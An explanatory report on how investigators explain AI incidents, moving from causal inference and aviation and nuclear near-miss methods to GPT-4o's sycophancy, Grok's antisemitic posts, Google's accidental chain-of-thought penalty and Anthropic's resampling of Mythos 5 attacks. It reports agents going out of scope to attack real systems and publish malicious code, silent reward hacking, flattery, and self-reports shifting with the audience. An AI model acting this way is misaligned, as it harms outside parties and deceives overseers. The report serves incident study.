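The log shows that the agent opened the list, which raises the probability of an honest mistake from 50% to 66%. If it had never opened the list, the probability would have dropped to 9%. Then the engineers find that the agent edited the report. This multiplies the odds of cheating by 20, and the probability of an honest mistake falls to 9%. If the agent had left the report alone, that probability would have risen only to 70%.

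That conclusion depends almost entirely on the 1%, which the engineers guessed. If honest agents often renumber reports to keep them tidy, the right figure might be 10%. The ratio would then be 2 instead of 20, and the engineers would be back at about 50%, where they started. They also have to avoid counting a clue twice. If the agent wrote "this test is obsolete" in its reasoning and again in its final message, the second statement adds very little evidence.

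In the PyPI case, the explanation that Mythos 5 sincerely believed it was in a simulation passes a hoop test, because the model wrote in its reasoning before the upload that it was in one. But that passage is only weak evidence of sincere belief unless we know how often models write such arguments as excuses. Another of Anthropic's incidents provides stronger evidence. There, the model recognised that its target was real and kept attacking, so belief in a simulation fails the hoop test for that part of the run.

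### Lieberson's objection

In "Small N's and Big Conclusions" (1991), the sociologist Stanley Lieberson attacked studies that claim to find a cause by comparing a handful of cases. Many of them relied on two methods from John Stuart Mill. In the method of agreement, researchers look for the one factor that all the cases with an outcome share. In the method of difference, they look for the one factor that separates a case with the outcome from a case without it.

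Slides from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate the method of agreement with four sick students who had eaten various combinations of pizza, hot dogs, chips and cake. The only food all four had eaten was coleslaw, so the method points to coleslaw as the cause. That could be a coincidence. If half the school ate coleslaw, four students who were ill for some other reason would all have eaten it one time in 16. The method could also miss the real cause. If one of the four had a virus and hadn't eaten the coleslaw, the method would rule out coleslaw even if it had poisoned the other three.

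Lieberson used drunk driving to show how the method of difference goes wrong. Suppose two drunk people drive home, and one meets a car coming from the right and crashes. The other meets nobody and arrives safely. Since both were drunk, a researcher using the method would rule out alcohol and conclude that the other car caused the crash. Lieberson argued that such reasoning works only if causes always produce their effects, each outcome has a single cause, causes don't interact, and the researcher has measured everything that matters without error.

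AI agents don't meet the first of these conditions, since Mythos 5 went out of scope in only some of its runs of AISI's challenge. An investigator who compared a run that went out of scope with one that didn't would have to rule out everything the two had in common as a cause, including the model, the prompt and the internet connection.

Defenders of process tracing can reply that they don't need the second driver to find out whether drink caused a crash. They would look at the first driver's blood alcohol, the skid marks and how late the driver braked. This is a good reply, but it relies on background knowledge. We know what late braking suggests about a drunk driver because researchers have studied thousands of drunk and sober drivers. Nobody has much of that knowledge about AI agents yet, which is why the engineers had to guess the 1%.

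The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Lieberson objected to drawing general causal conclusions from a few comparisons, but did not claim that studying a case closely is worthless. Process tracers generally accept that explaining one case does not show how often the same cause operates elsewhere. Ragin recommends combining evidence from within cases with comparisons across them.

### "Why did it happen?" and "What would this change do?"

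In *Why ask why?*, Gelman and Imbens (2013) raise a different difficulty, which more cases would not remove. They distinguish forward causal questions, about what a particular change would do, from reverse causal questions, about what caused an outcome.

"How much would a $100 donation change a challenger's expected vote share?" is a forward question. It has an answer, though the answer is hard to estimate. "Why do members of Congress raise so much more money than their challengers?" is a reverse question. Donors may like to back winners or want favours, and sitting members may be better known or better politicians. These explanations could all be partly true, and even with complete data there would be no single right answer. Similarly, Gelman and Imbens say that if one researcher attributes tall people's higher earnings to their health and another to childhood nutrition, both could be right.

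This criticism is awkward for people whose job is to explain single events. Pepinsky had argued that ethnic voting explained the result of Malaysia's 2013 general election, and in *Reverse Causal Questions* (2013) he acknowledged that the criticism applied to his own work.

Gelman and Imbens still want people to ask why. When a small town has a surprising number of cancers, asking why may lead researchers to a carcinogen. They may instead find that the town's residents differ from people elsewhere, or that in a country with thousands of towns a few will have clusters by chance. A "why" question is a sign that something doesn't fit the existing model, and it prompts forward questions that researchers can test. Gelman had already conceded in *Causality and Statistical Learning* (2010) that reverse questions are often more interesting and motivate much of social science, while forward ones are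 "more doable".

Whether an incident needs explaining depends on what people expected. Melanie Mitchell's remark about the AISI case, that an AI asked to hack will hack, implies there was little to explain. Someone who expected the agent to respect its limits would have more to explain. The two could argue for a long time about why it happened, but they could agree on how to answer a question about what the agent would do in future, such as how often it would invent people if the prompt forbade it to contact outsiders.

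Forward questions can also be about the past. Gelman and Imbens include any question about what difference a specific factor made. So "would Mythos 5 have uploaded the package if the prompt had listed the systems in scope?" is a well-defined question about a single incident, while "what was the cause?" is not.

### Putting a number on a near miss

Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has estimated how close events at American reactors came to damaging the core. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes two calculations. If an event such as a loss of outside power disrupted the plant, analysts estimate the probability of core damage given the disruption and any accompanying equipment failures. If equipment was faulty but nothing disrupted the plant, they estimate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An event generally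 counts as a precursor if the estimated probability or increase is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. A plant has two emergency diesel generators, and each fails to start 2% of the time, independently of the other. If the plant loses outside power and neither generator starts, there is a 10% chance that staff won't restore power in time to save the core. One night a storm cuts the power. One generator is broken, but the other starts and the core is undamaged. The analysts take the broken generator as given and treat the working one as if it could have failed. The probability of core damage was therefore 2% × 10%, or one in 500, which makes this a significant precursor.

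Now suppose there was no storm, and an inspector finds that the generator has been broken for a month. If the chance of losing outside power in a month is 0.3%, the fault raised the probability of core damage by about six in a million. That makes the event about 340 times less serious than the same fault during the storm.

In April 2024 a gasket failed on an emergency generator at the FitzPatrick plant in New York State, and oil leaked out. NRC rated this "White", meaning that it raised the probability of core damage by at least one in a million but less than one in 100,000. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio found a far worse problem. Leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. NRC analysts estimated that the plant's faults had raised the probability of core damage by about six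 in 1,000.

A regulator can use numbers like these to rank events that all ended without an accident. The calculation requires a failure rate for every layer of defence, and it omits any layer or type of failure that nobody thought of. AI developers have hardly any such rates. Nobody knows how many maintainers in 100 would have approved the malicious code in the AISI case. Developers could measure some of the missing figures, though, such as how long harmful packages usually stay on PyPI.

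### Why near misses reassure people

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University have found in a series of experiments that people tend to treat near misses as successes. In one, participants judged the manager of a space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager much more like the successful one than like the one whose mission failed.

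In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive an imaginary Mars rover through a dust storm that could wreck it. Everyone knew the odds, but those who also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on.

However, judging the risk lower after a near miss isn't always a mistake. A near miss shows that the danger arose, which should raise the estimate, and that something stopped it, which should lower it. The two people in the earlier table of priors both expected one incident per decade. Suppose the incident is an attack by an AI agent, and both people think every success rate is equally likely, so they put the chance that an attack succeeds at 50%. If an attack then occurs within a year and fails, each should lower that chance to a third.

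| | Successful attacks per year, before | After one failed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Weak prior | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Strong prior | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The person with the weak prior has learned that attacks are more common than they thought, and should worry more. The person with the strong prior already knew roughly how common attacks were and has learned mostly about the defences, so should worry slightly less. This doesn't excuse the people with the rover, because they already knew the odds. This reasoning also assumes that the defences stopped the attack. If the maintainer refused the code for a reason that wouldn't apply next time, the refusal is weaker evidence about future attacks.

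How people interpret a near miss also affects whether they take precautions. In later experiments on hurricanes, Dillon, Tinsley and a colleague found that people became less inclined to protect themselves when they heard only that a house had come through earlier storms undamaged. They became more inclined to do so when reminded how close the damage had come, for example by hearing that a tree had just missed the house.

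Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) reports on a study by Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley using data from 1990 to 2007. Airlines learned from near misses, but only from those in a category already known to have caused accidents. This is a problem for AI, where few categories of accident exist yet.

Even when people recognise the danger, the warning may not reach anyone who will act on it. American pilots who report incidents confidentially to a national system receive limited protection from punishment. According to Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, the system's analysts noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even though they were following at the prescribed distance. The reports never reached the right officials at the Federal Aviation Administration,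 and nobody took corrective action until after several accidents.

The same thing may have happened near Washington's Reagan National Airport, where an airliner and an army helicopter collided in January 2025, killing 67 people. According to ThinkReliability, a consultancy, investigators counted 15,214 earlier occasions, in just over three years, when a helicopter and a commercial plane came within a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of them, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

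### How aviation investigators write their reports

Under international rules, the final report on an air accident has separate parts for factual information, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations, which a "lesson" tends to mix. The only purpose of an investigation under these rules is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, reports by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) set out findings, a probable cause and recommendations, and the law bars their use in lawsuits for damages.

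The crash of Southwest Flight 1455 shows why the separation is useful. On March 5, 2000, the plane ran off the runway at Burbank, broke through a 14-foot metal fence and stopped near a petrol station. Investigators established that it had touched down at 182 knots, when the target was 138. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's excessive speed and steep descent, and their failure to abandon the landing. It named the air traffic controller as a contributing factor, for putting the plane where the only safe choice was to go around.

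According to Georgetown University, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley instead cite the crash as a case of "normalization of deviance", in which a risky habit becomes ordinary because nothing has gone wrong yet. Pilots called this kind of steep, fast approach a "slam dunk". The researchers could reach their own explanation because the board had published the facts separately from its view of the cause.

Investigators can also make recommendations before they know the cause. Six weeks after the Washington collision, long before determining a probable cause, the NTSB urged the aviation authority to ban helicopters from part of the route whenever planes were using certain runways.

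Some people in aviation doubt that single events deserve so much attention now that airlines share enormous amounts of flight data. *Declaration of Independence* (Rosenkrans, 2011) reports that some saw an investigation board's work on individual near-collisions as out of step with the times. Early signs were that these investigations helped to reduce the risks quickly. Pooled data are better for measuring how common a problem is, but someone investigating a single near-collision can ask the pilots what they were thinking.

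### The trouble with "root cause"

Many organisations look for the "root cause" of an accident, often by asking "why?" about five times. METR has used the term in calling for investigations of AI incidents. For Flight 1455, the answers might be that the plane left the runway because it landed too fast, and it landed too fast because it came in too steeply. It came in too steeply because the controller had left it too high and too close to the runway. The crew went ahead anyway because steep approaches had become normal, and they had become normal because nobody had stopped them.

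An investigator could stop at any of these answers and call it the root cause, or could go on to ask why nobody had stopped them. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen observed that analysts tend to stop when they reach something familiar that they know how to fix, so a training department will find a lack of training. The chain also leaves out other factors that affected the outcome. A longer runway, for example, might have turned the crash into a frightening landing, but it appears in none of the five answers. In 1995 the organisational researcher John Carroll called the appeal of a single answer "root cause seduction".

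Asking why repeatedly helps investigators look past the pilot who made the last mistake, and they can do this without choosing a single root cause. Australia's transport investigators, for example, avoid the word "cause" and list "contributing factors" instead. But a company with 20 unranked factors may fix the cheapest three and declare the matter closed. To rank them, it would have to ask what effect changing each one would have, which Gelman and Imbens call a forward causal question.

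Flight Safety Foundation also complains that investigators look at the events before an accident in isolation, even though most of those events will have happened many times before and ended well. In the foundation's example, half of the incidents in one sector of airspace occur while planes are climbing or descending, but planes there spend only 10% of their flying time doing so. Climbing and descending therefore lead to nine times as many incidents per hour as level flight. An investigator who blames a steep approach, or a vague prompt given to an AI agent, similarly needs to know how common such approaches or prompts are overall.

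## Tracing a product failure to a known change

When a released chatbot starts to misbehave, its developer usually has a list of everything that changed shortly before. The developer can undo those changes, all at once or one by one, and see whether the behaviour stops. That makes product failures the easiest AI incidents to explain. But the explanations that companies gave for the best-known failures of 2025 rest on very different amounts of evidence.

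### Reverting, comparing and removing

If the behaviour stops after a developer reverts to the version before the change, something in the change was probably a but-for cause, unless something else changed at the same time. Suppose a chatbot on a social network starts insulting people on Tuesday, and on Wednesday its developer reverts Monday's update. Thousands of users may have turned up to provoke more insults once the first ones went viral, and they may have got bored by Wednesday. In that case, the insults would have declined even without the revert.

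A developer can avoid this problem by comparing the update with an unchanged version on the same messages, as the furniture shop's manager needed to do. Bored users can't affect the result, and the comparison also shows how much difference the update made. But the developer has to choose messages like the ones that caused the trouble.

Neither method shows which part of the update was responsible. Ablation can, by removing one component at a time. Re-running an agent from a point in its transcript with one line deleted applies the same idea to a single run. Deleting a sentence from a prompt and trying again takes minutes, but removing one component of training means retraining the model without it, which can be very expensive. Companies therefore tend to have better evidence about their prompts than about their training.

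Ablation becomes harder to interpret when components work together. In an invented example, a developer gives a chatbot a memory of past conversations and trains it with a reward for pleasing users. The table shows how often each version flatters users.

| | No reward for pleasing users | Reward for pleasing users |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 5% | 6% |
| Memory | 6% | 30% |

The memory and the reward each raise flattery by only 1 point when added alone, so each looks harmless. Together they raise it by 25 points, and removing either one from the finished product lowers it by 24. An engineer who tests by removal will therefore blame whichever change they remove first. The two 24-point drops add up to 48 points, more than the whole increase, so they can't be read as each change's share. Both changes are but-for causes, and there is no correct way to divide the blame between them. Testing every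 combination would show how the changes interact, but ten changes have 1,024 combinations.

### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

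OpenAI published two explanations within a week. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Willison (2025), a programmer who follows these products closely, called that account "relatively thin" and was much happier with the second.

The second account described an update that combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward signal, a score used in training to make some responses more likely, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

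This account was more detailed than the first but less certain. OpenAI called it an "early assessment" and said that each change "may have played a part". The rollback is good evidence that the update as a whole caused the problem, although the new system prompt, introduced less than a day earlier, probably accounts for some of the improvement. The evidence that the thumbs-up signal contributed is weaker. The effect is plausible because people often like to hear that they are right, but OpenAI did not report training a version without the signal, so the popular explanation that thumbs-up ratings made ChatGPT sycophantic is a reasonable guess. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

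Fortune (2025) reported a rival explanation from a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback and looked for differences that could have caused the flattery. The earlier prompt told the model to match the user's "vibe", and the later one told it to avoid flattery. But OpenAI had just rewritten the prompt to treat the problem, and an instruction not to flatter people may reduce flattery whatever caused it. The difference between the prompts therefore shows how OpenAI responded, but it may tell us nothing about the cause.

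OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. One test was a well-designed A/B test, in which some users got the new version while others kept the old one for comparison. The users who tried the new GPT-4o seemed to like it. But the test mainly measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them, even if it earns them by flattery.

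OpenAI's other tests had looked good too, but none of those required for a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company launched it anyway and later called this "the wrong call". It concluded that it should give such testers more weight, which is sensible, but it didn't say how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine. The record was also short, since OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before each launch. That may well prevent a repeat, but it would not have caught the later rise in GPT-5.1's mentions of goblins.

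Sycophancy existed before this update. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found it in five leading AI assistants from several companies, and showed that human raters sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one. Two months after the rollback, thezvi, in *AI #123*, quoted a user who complained that ChatGPT was still praising terrible ideas, such as edible chair legs. One complaint proves little, but it fits the earlier research. The update explains why sycophancy suddenly increased in April 2025, but not why there was already so much of it.

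### Grok and the three instructions

On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that an update to the software around the model accidentally brought back a set of old instructions at about 11 pm Pacific time on July 7, and that they stayed live for 16 hours.

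xAI said it had then used ablations to find the lines responsible. Willison (2025) reproduces the three that it blamed. The first said that Grok was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The second told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its reply, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to reinforce any hate speech already in a thread.

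Ablation was the right method, and the mechanism is believable, because a bot that copies the tone of an extremist thread will sound like an extremist. But xAI didn't say how many threads it had replayed, how often Grok produced hate speech with all the lines in place, or how far the rate fell when it removed each one. Readers therefore can't tell whether one line caused most of the hate speech or the three worked together, like the memory and the reward in the invented example.

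The dates also don't fully fit xAI's account. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) points to a different change. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI added a line to Grok's public instructions telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. That line isn't among the three that xAI blamed. On July 6, TechCrunch reported that Grok was already complaining about the influence of Jewish executives in Hollywood. Those posts were much milder than the ones on July 8, but an update on the night of July 7 can't have caused them. xAI also deleted the weekend line on July 8, so Grok's recovery doesn't show which change mattered more.

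xAI added that the cause was independent of the language model behind Grok. This is right in one sense. The company had not replaced the model that night, so the model can't explain why the worst posts began when they did. But none of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and plenty of people have told a chatbot to be engaging and match their tone without getting that result. Czopek thought that Grok's training had probably contributed.

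Musk seemed to think so too. Maginative quotes a post of July 13 in which he complained about the political slant of internet text, which language models learn from. Around the same time, he wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt but that too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model. These were opinions, but somebody could test them by giving the three lines and the same threads to other companies' models. If those models' replies stayed civil, Grok's model was a but-for cause as well. The revert would then have removed only a trigger, and a different instruction could set off the same behaviour.

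This was also the third time in five months that xAI had blamed Grok's instructions. In February an employee had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May an unauthorised change had made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Undoing each change worked, but bad instructions had reached the public all three times. That is a reason to recommend stricter review of every change, even if we don't know which sentence made Grok call itself MechaHitler.

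### Three faults at the same time

In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. In its post-mortem, Anthropic attributed the problem to three separate, overlapping bugs. Some users had suspected that the company was quietly serving a weaker model at busy times.

| Fault | Began | What users could notice | Anthropic's fix began |
|---|---|---|---|
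| Some requests went to servers set up for very long texts | August 5 | Worse answers, mainly from Sonnet 4 | September 4 |
| A wrong setting on one type of chip | August 25 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, broken code | September 2 |
| An error in the software that picks the next word | About August 25 | Poor word choices, mainly from Haiku 3.5 | September 4 |

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, so two people could send the same request and see different faults or none. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the complaints looked like normal variation at first. An engineer looking for a single cause of all the complaints would not have found one, and might have decided that users were imagining things. Fixing one fault would have left many complaints in place, which would have made it seem that the fault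 was not a cause.

Anthropic's diagnosis changed as it investigated. In early September, the company announced that it had found and fixed two bugs. On September 12, its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), added that the second bug had also affected another model, Opus 3. The post-mortem five days later listed three bugs. Anyone who drew a lesson from the first announcement would have relied on an incomplete list.

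The routing fault shows how reverting a change can hide a problem. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that the fault affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine change to how Anthropic shared traffic between servers misrouted many more. In the worst hour, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Undoing that day's change would have stopped most of the new complaints but left the original bug in place.

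The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted it had failed to notice the problems for too long. Part of the reason is that chance can move a test score more than these faults would. Suppose a test has 500 questions and Claude normally gets 80% right. Chance alone moves the score by up to about 3.5 points either way. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted and every misrouted answer were wrong, the score would fall by 0.6 points. If 16% were misrouted, and one in ten of the misrouted answers that would have been right were spoiled, the score would fall by only 1.3 points.

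Anthropic also made the stronger claim that the problems were "due to infrastructure bugs alone" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Fixing the bugs can show that they did harm, but ruling out other causes would have required showing that quality then returned fully to its old level. Anthropic published no such measurement. The users who suspected deliberate cuts had no good evidence either.

After this episode Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and constant checks on the live service. Seven months later, much the same thing happened in Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again blames three overlapping changes:

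- On March 4, 2026, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster.
- On March 26 it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour.
- On April 16 it added an instruction to keep answers short.

The bug can't explain the problems users reported in early March, because it didn't exist yet, and the instruction can't explain any reported before April 16. Anthropic's own tests and staff again failed to reproduce the problems at first. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and the company needed more than a week to confirm it. The 2025 faults were in the systems that run the model, while these were in the product built around it, so better checks on those systems did not protect the product.

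Weeks of testing before the launch had found no harm from the April instruction. Anthropic's engineers later used ablation, removing lines from the prompt one at a time, and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed that the instruction had lowered performance by 3%. With enough tests, one will show a drop by chance. Anthropic didn't say how many it had run, but it found the same drop in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Deleting the instruction had almost no downside, so the company was right not to wait for better evidence.

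### Google's accidental penalty

A developer can know exactly what it changed and still misread the effect. During training, models sometimes engage in reward hacking, which means finding a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly, such as making a program pass its tests without repairing it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. No released model came from that run.

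*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Openly discussed shortcuts, measured by how often words related to hacking appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61% over the run. Someone who saw only that number would conclude that the penalty had cut cheating by more than half, and might recommend it to other developers.

Features of the solutions that tend to go with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the model began with 100 hacks in a fixed number of tasks, and hacks also increased by 26%, the number it didn't mention would rise from about 11 to about 46.

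| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On these assumptions, cheating increased, silent cheating roughly quadrupled, and the number of hacks the model mentioned fell by only about 10%. The 61% drop is much larger because it counts words, and a model can mention a hack once instead of five times.

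Google also had an approximate control, a comparable run in which the penalty no longer reached the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run. This is good evidence that the penalty suppressed those mentions, although there was only one run of each kind. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra hacking, because models often discover more shortcuts as training goes on.

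Silent shortcuts can have other causes too. Golechha, Black and Bloom at AISI compared two training runs, one with a KL penalty, a standard technique that keeps a model from drifting too far from its starting point. Both models learned to cheat, but only the one with the KL penalty wrote reasoning that didn't match what it did. So silent cheating by another company's model doesn't by itself show that the company made Google's mistake.

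Dragan and Popa use the episode to illustrate why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. It is apparently easy to penalise reasoning by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought), Anthropic had done it more than once. An investigator who finds nothing suspicious in an agent's reasoning therefore needs to know how the developer trained the agent.

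### What outsiders can check

Users could see the GPT-4o and Grok failures, but the companies hold nearly all the evidence about their causes. A company may also find it easier to blame old code that it has already deleted than a model that it still sells. xAI's account may still be true, but this is a good reason to ask for numbers. A company could publish how many times it ran each version and how often the behaviour appeared. It could also list every change it made in the weeks before the failure, including those it thinks were irrelevant. In xAI's case, that list would have included the line added over the July 4 weekend.

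Explanations that attribute a failure to training will probably remain the hardest to check. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which pressures during training make a trait more common, and reports successful tests on several training set-ups. A similar method might eventually show how much the thumbs-up signal contributed to GPT-4o's flattery, but only OpenAI has the training data and reward signals needed to find out.

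Outsiders can do more when a failure shows up in a product's answers. Anthropic said it was able to find the Claude Code faults because users sent in feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples. Someone who had run the same 200 programming tasks every week since February could have dated the larger problems independently. That many tasks can reveal a drop of 10 points, but not one of 3%.

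## Re-running an agent incident to test its explanation

Investigators of an agent incident can test an explanation by resampling, which means restarting the same model from any point in the transcript, with or without edits. They can rarely compare versions before and after a change, as a developer can after a product failure, because nobody changed anything during the run. Anthropic and AISI both used resampling in 2026, and Anthropic's results led it to withdraw its first explanation of why its models had attacked real systems.

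### How resampling works

The investigator first picks a point just before the action that needs explaining. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines the PyPI case in detail. One such point there was the 67th of almost 1,900 actions, where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the malicious package. The investigator gives the model everything up to that point and lets it continue, many times. Some continuations go ahead with the plan, and their share of the total is the baseline. Another model makes up the replies that real systems would have sent, so nothing reaches the internet.

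The investigator then edits one piece of evidence, such as a server's reply, and reruns the model many times. If the model goes ahead with the action much less often, the original evidence was a but-for cause, at least from that point on. If the rate stays the same, that counts against any explanation that depends on that evidence.

At action 67, Anthropic added signs that the server was real, such as genuine-looking certificate details. The share of re-runs in which Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the added signs had no clear effect on how often it acted outside the test network, which it did in about 45% of re-runs with or without them.

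The starting point of a re-run strongly affects the result. A model that starts late in the transcript reads a long record of its own attack and may continue because the attack is already under way. Anthropic measured this effect by inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, Mythos 5 never stopped. It stopped in 90% of re-runs when the reminder was the last thing it read, in 55% when one step of its own activity followed the reminder, and in 40% when three steps did.

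Anthropic guessed in July that its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had said which systems were in scope. But these reminders lost much of their force within three steps, so an instruction at the very beginning might have faded too. It might still have kept the model from forming the plan at all, which re-runs from the middle can't test. But in AISI's test the prompt did list the networks in scope, and Mythos 5 sometimes left them anyway, so Anthropic's guess looks too hopeful.

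An investigator can also edit the model's reasoning instead of its evidence, by writing the first sentence of its next thought and letting the model continue from there. This shows what the model would do if it had that thought, but not how likely the model is to have it.

Re-runs are cheap, but even thousands of them from one point in one transcript add little about other cases.

### Replicas and questions

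In a simulated replication, the investigator builds a test environment that imitates the conditions of the incident. The model starts from the beginning and makes every decision itself, so the investigator can see whether it would begin an attack, while resampling mostly shows whether it would continue one.

The main weakness of re-running an incident is that the replica really is a simulation. Mythos 5 wrongly called the internet simulated in the PyPI case, but if a model writes this in a replica, it is correct, which makes its attack harder to interpret. Rates of bad behaviour in Anthropic's replicas are probably also too high, because the AI that plays the outside world tries to draw out such behaviour.

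Replicas and re-runs can give very different impressions of the same model. In AISI's simulated scenarios, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. But when Järviniemi and colleagues gave those two models Mythos 5's notes from the real incident, with an attack already under way, both frequently continued the attack. The first result matters more to a company whose agents start each job from scratch, and the second to one whose agents take over unfinished work from other agents.

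The simplest method is to interrupt the transcript and ask the model what it is doing and why. This only works if the model knows why it acted and reports it honestly, and the answer can depend on how the question is worded. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorised to access the company it was attacking, it said yes in 75% of answers. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation, and whether it covered a real company's live system, Opus 4.7 always conceded that the authorisation did not. This was correct, but the question strongly suggested that answer and chatbots tend to agree with people, so the concession doesn't show that Opus 4.7 knew this during the attack.

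Mythos 5's answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of ordinary answers, and in 27% when told the answer was a private note that the operators would not see.

Anthropic tried to avoid relying on self-reports by using interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into words. In 234 actions, Mythos 5's reasoning described the environment as simulated. For 44 of these, the tool's description of the internal activity suggested that the environment was real. But these tools can produce made-up details, and Anthropic treats the result as only a weak hint.

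Anthropic says that in practice it trusts the chain of thought and the answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is surprising, since the chain of thought had misled the company in July. Resampling has an advantage because it compares two rates. Anthropic used AI graders to classify most of the output, and a grader that is too strict or too lenient will distort that comparison less than it would distort a single rate.

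### How Anthropic's explanation changed

On July 30, 2026, six days after finding the first three incidents, Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures. It said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic based this on the models' chain of thought, where they regularly called the internet simulated. If so, the models had made an honest mistake, and the obvious remedy was to configure the tests properly.

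A few days later, AISI was more careful about its own incident. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes AISI researchers as unsure how far the agent "believed it was in a fictional test scenario."

On September 9, Anthropic withdrew its claim, writing that it should not have made such strong statements about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, which means interpreting the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic did not accuse Mythos 5 of lying, because it found no evidence that the model was aware of misleading anyone.

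Some of the evidence for bias is weaker than it looks. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the PyPI run in isolation, and they judged 79% of the pieces to have come from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly recognised only 1% as signs of the real internet, treated 72% as part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for the rest. But the model in the original run had been told in its prompt that there was no internet access, and the copies had not. An unbiased reader who trusted that prompt would also have been slower to conclude that the internet was real.

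The prompt can't explain why Mythos 5's answers changed during the run. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, Mythos 5 acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and to almost zero by the time it published the package. A fair reader should have become more likely to acknowledge the possibility, because signs that the internet was real kept appearing.

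Twice during the run, the model replaced its long record with a short summary and continued from that, a standard step called compaction. After the second compaction, the share of answers acknowledging real effects rose back to about 40%. The outside world had not changed, so the text that had built up before the summary was probably part of the reason the model had acknowledged real effects less often.

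### What the re-runs showed for three models

Anthropic's July explanation covered three models. The re-runs suggest that it was wrong for one of them and incomplete for the other two.

| Model | Edit | What Anthropic counted | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | Any use of the company's site | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site that access was not permitted | Any use of the company's site | 69% | 23% |
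| Internal research model | An invented company name in place of the real one | Stopping within ten actions | 5.5% | 0% |
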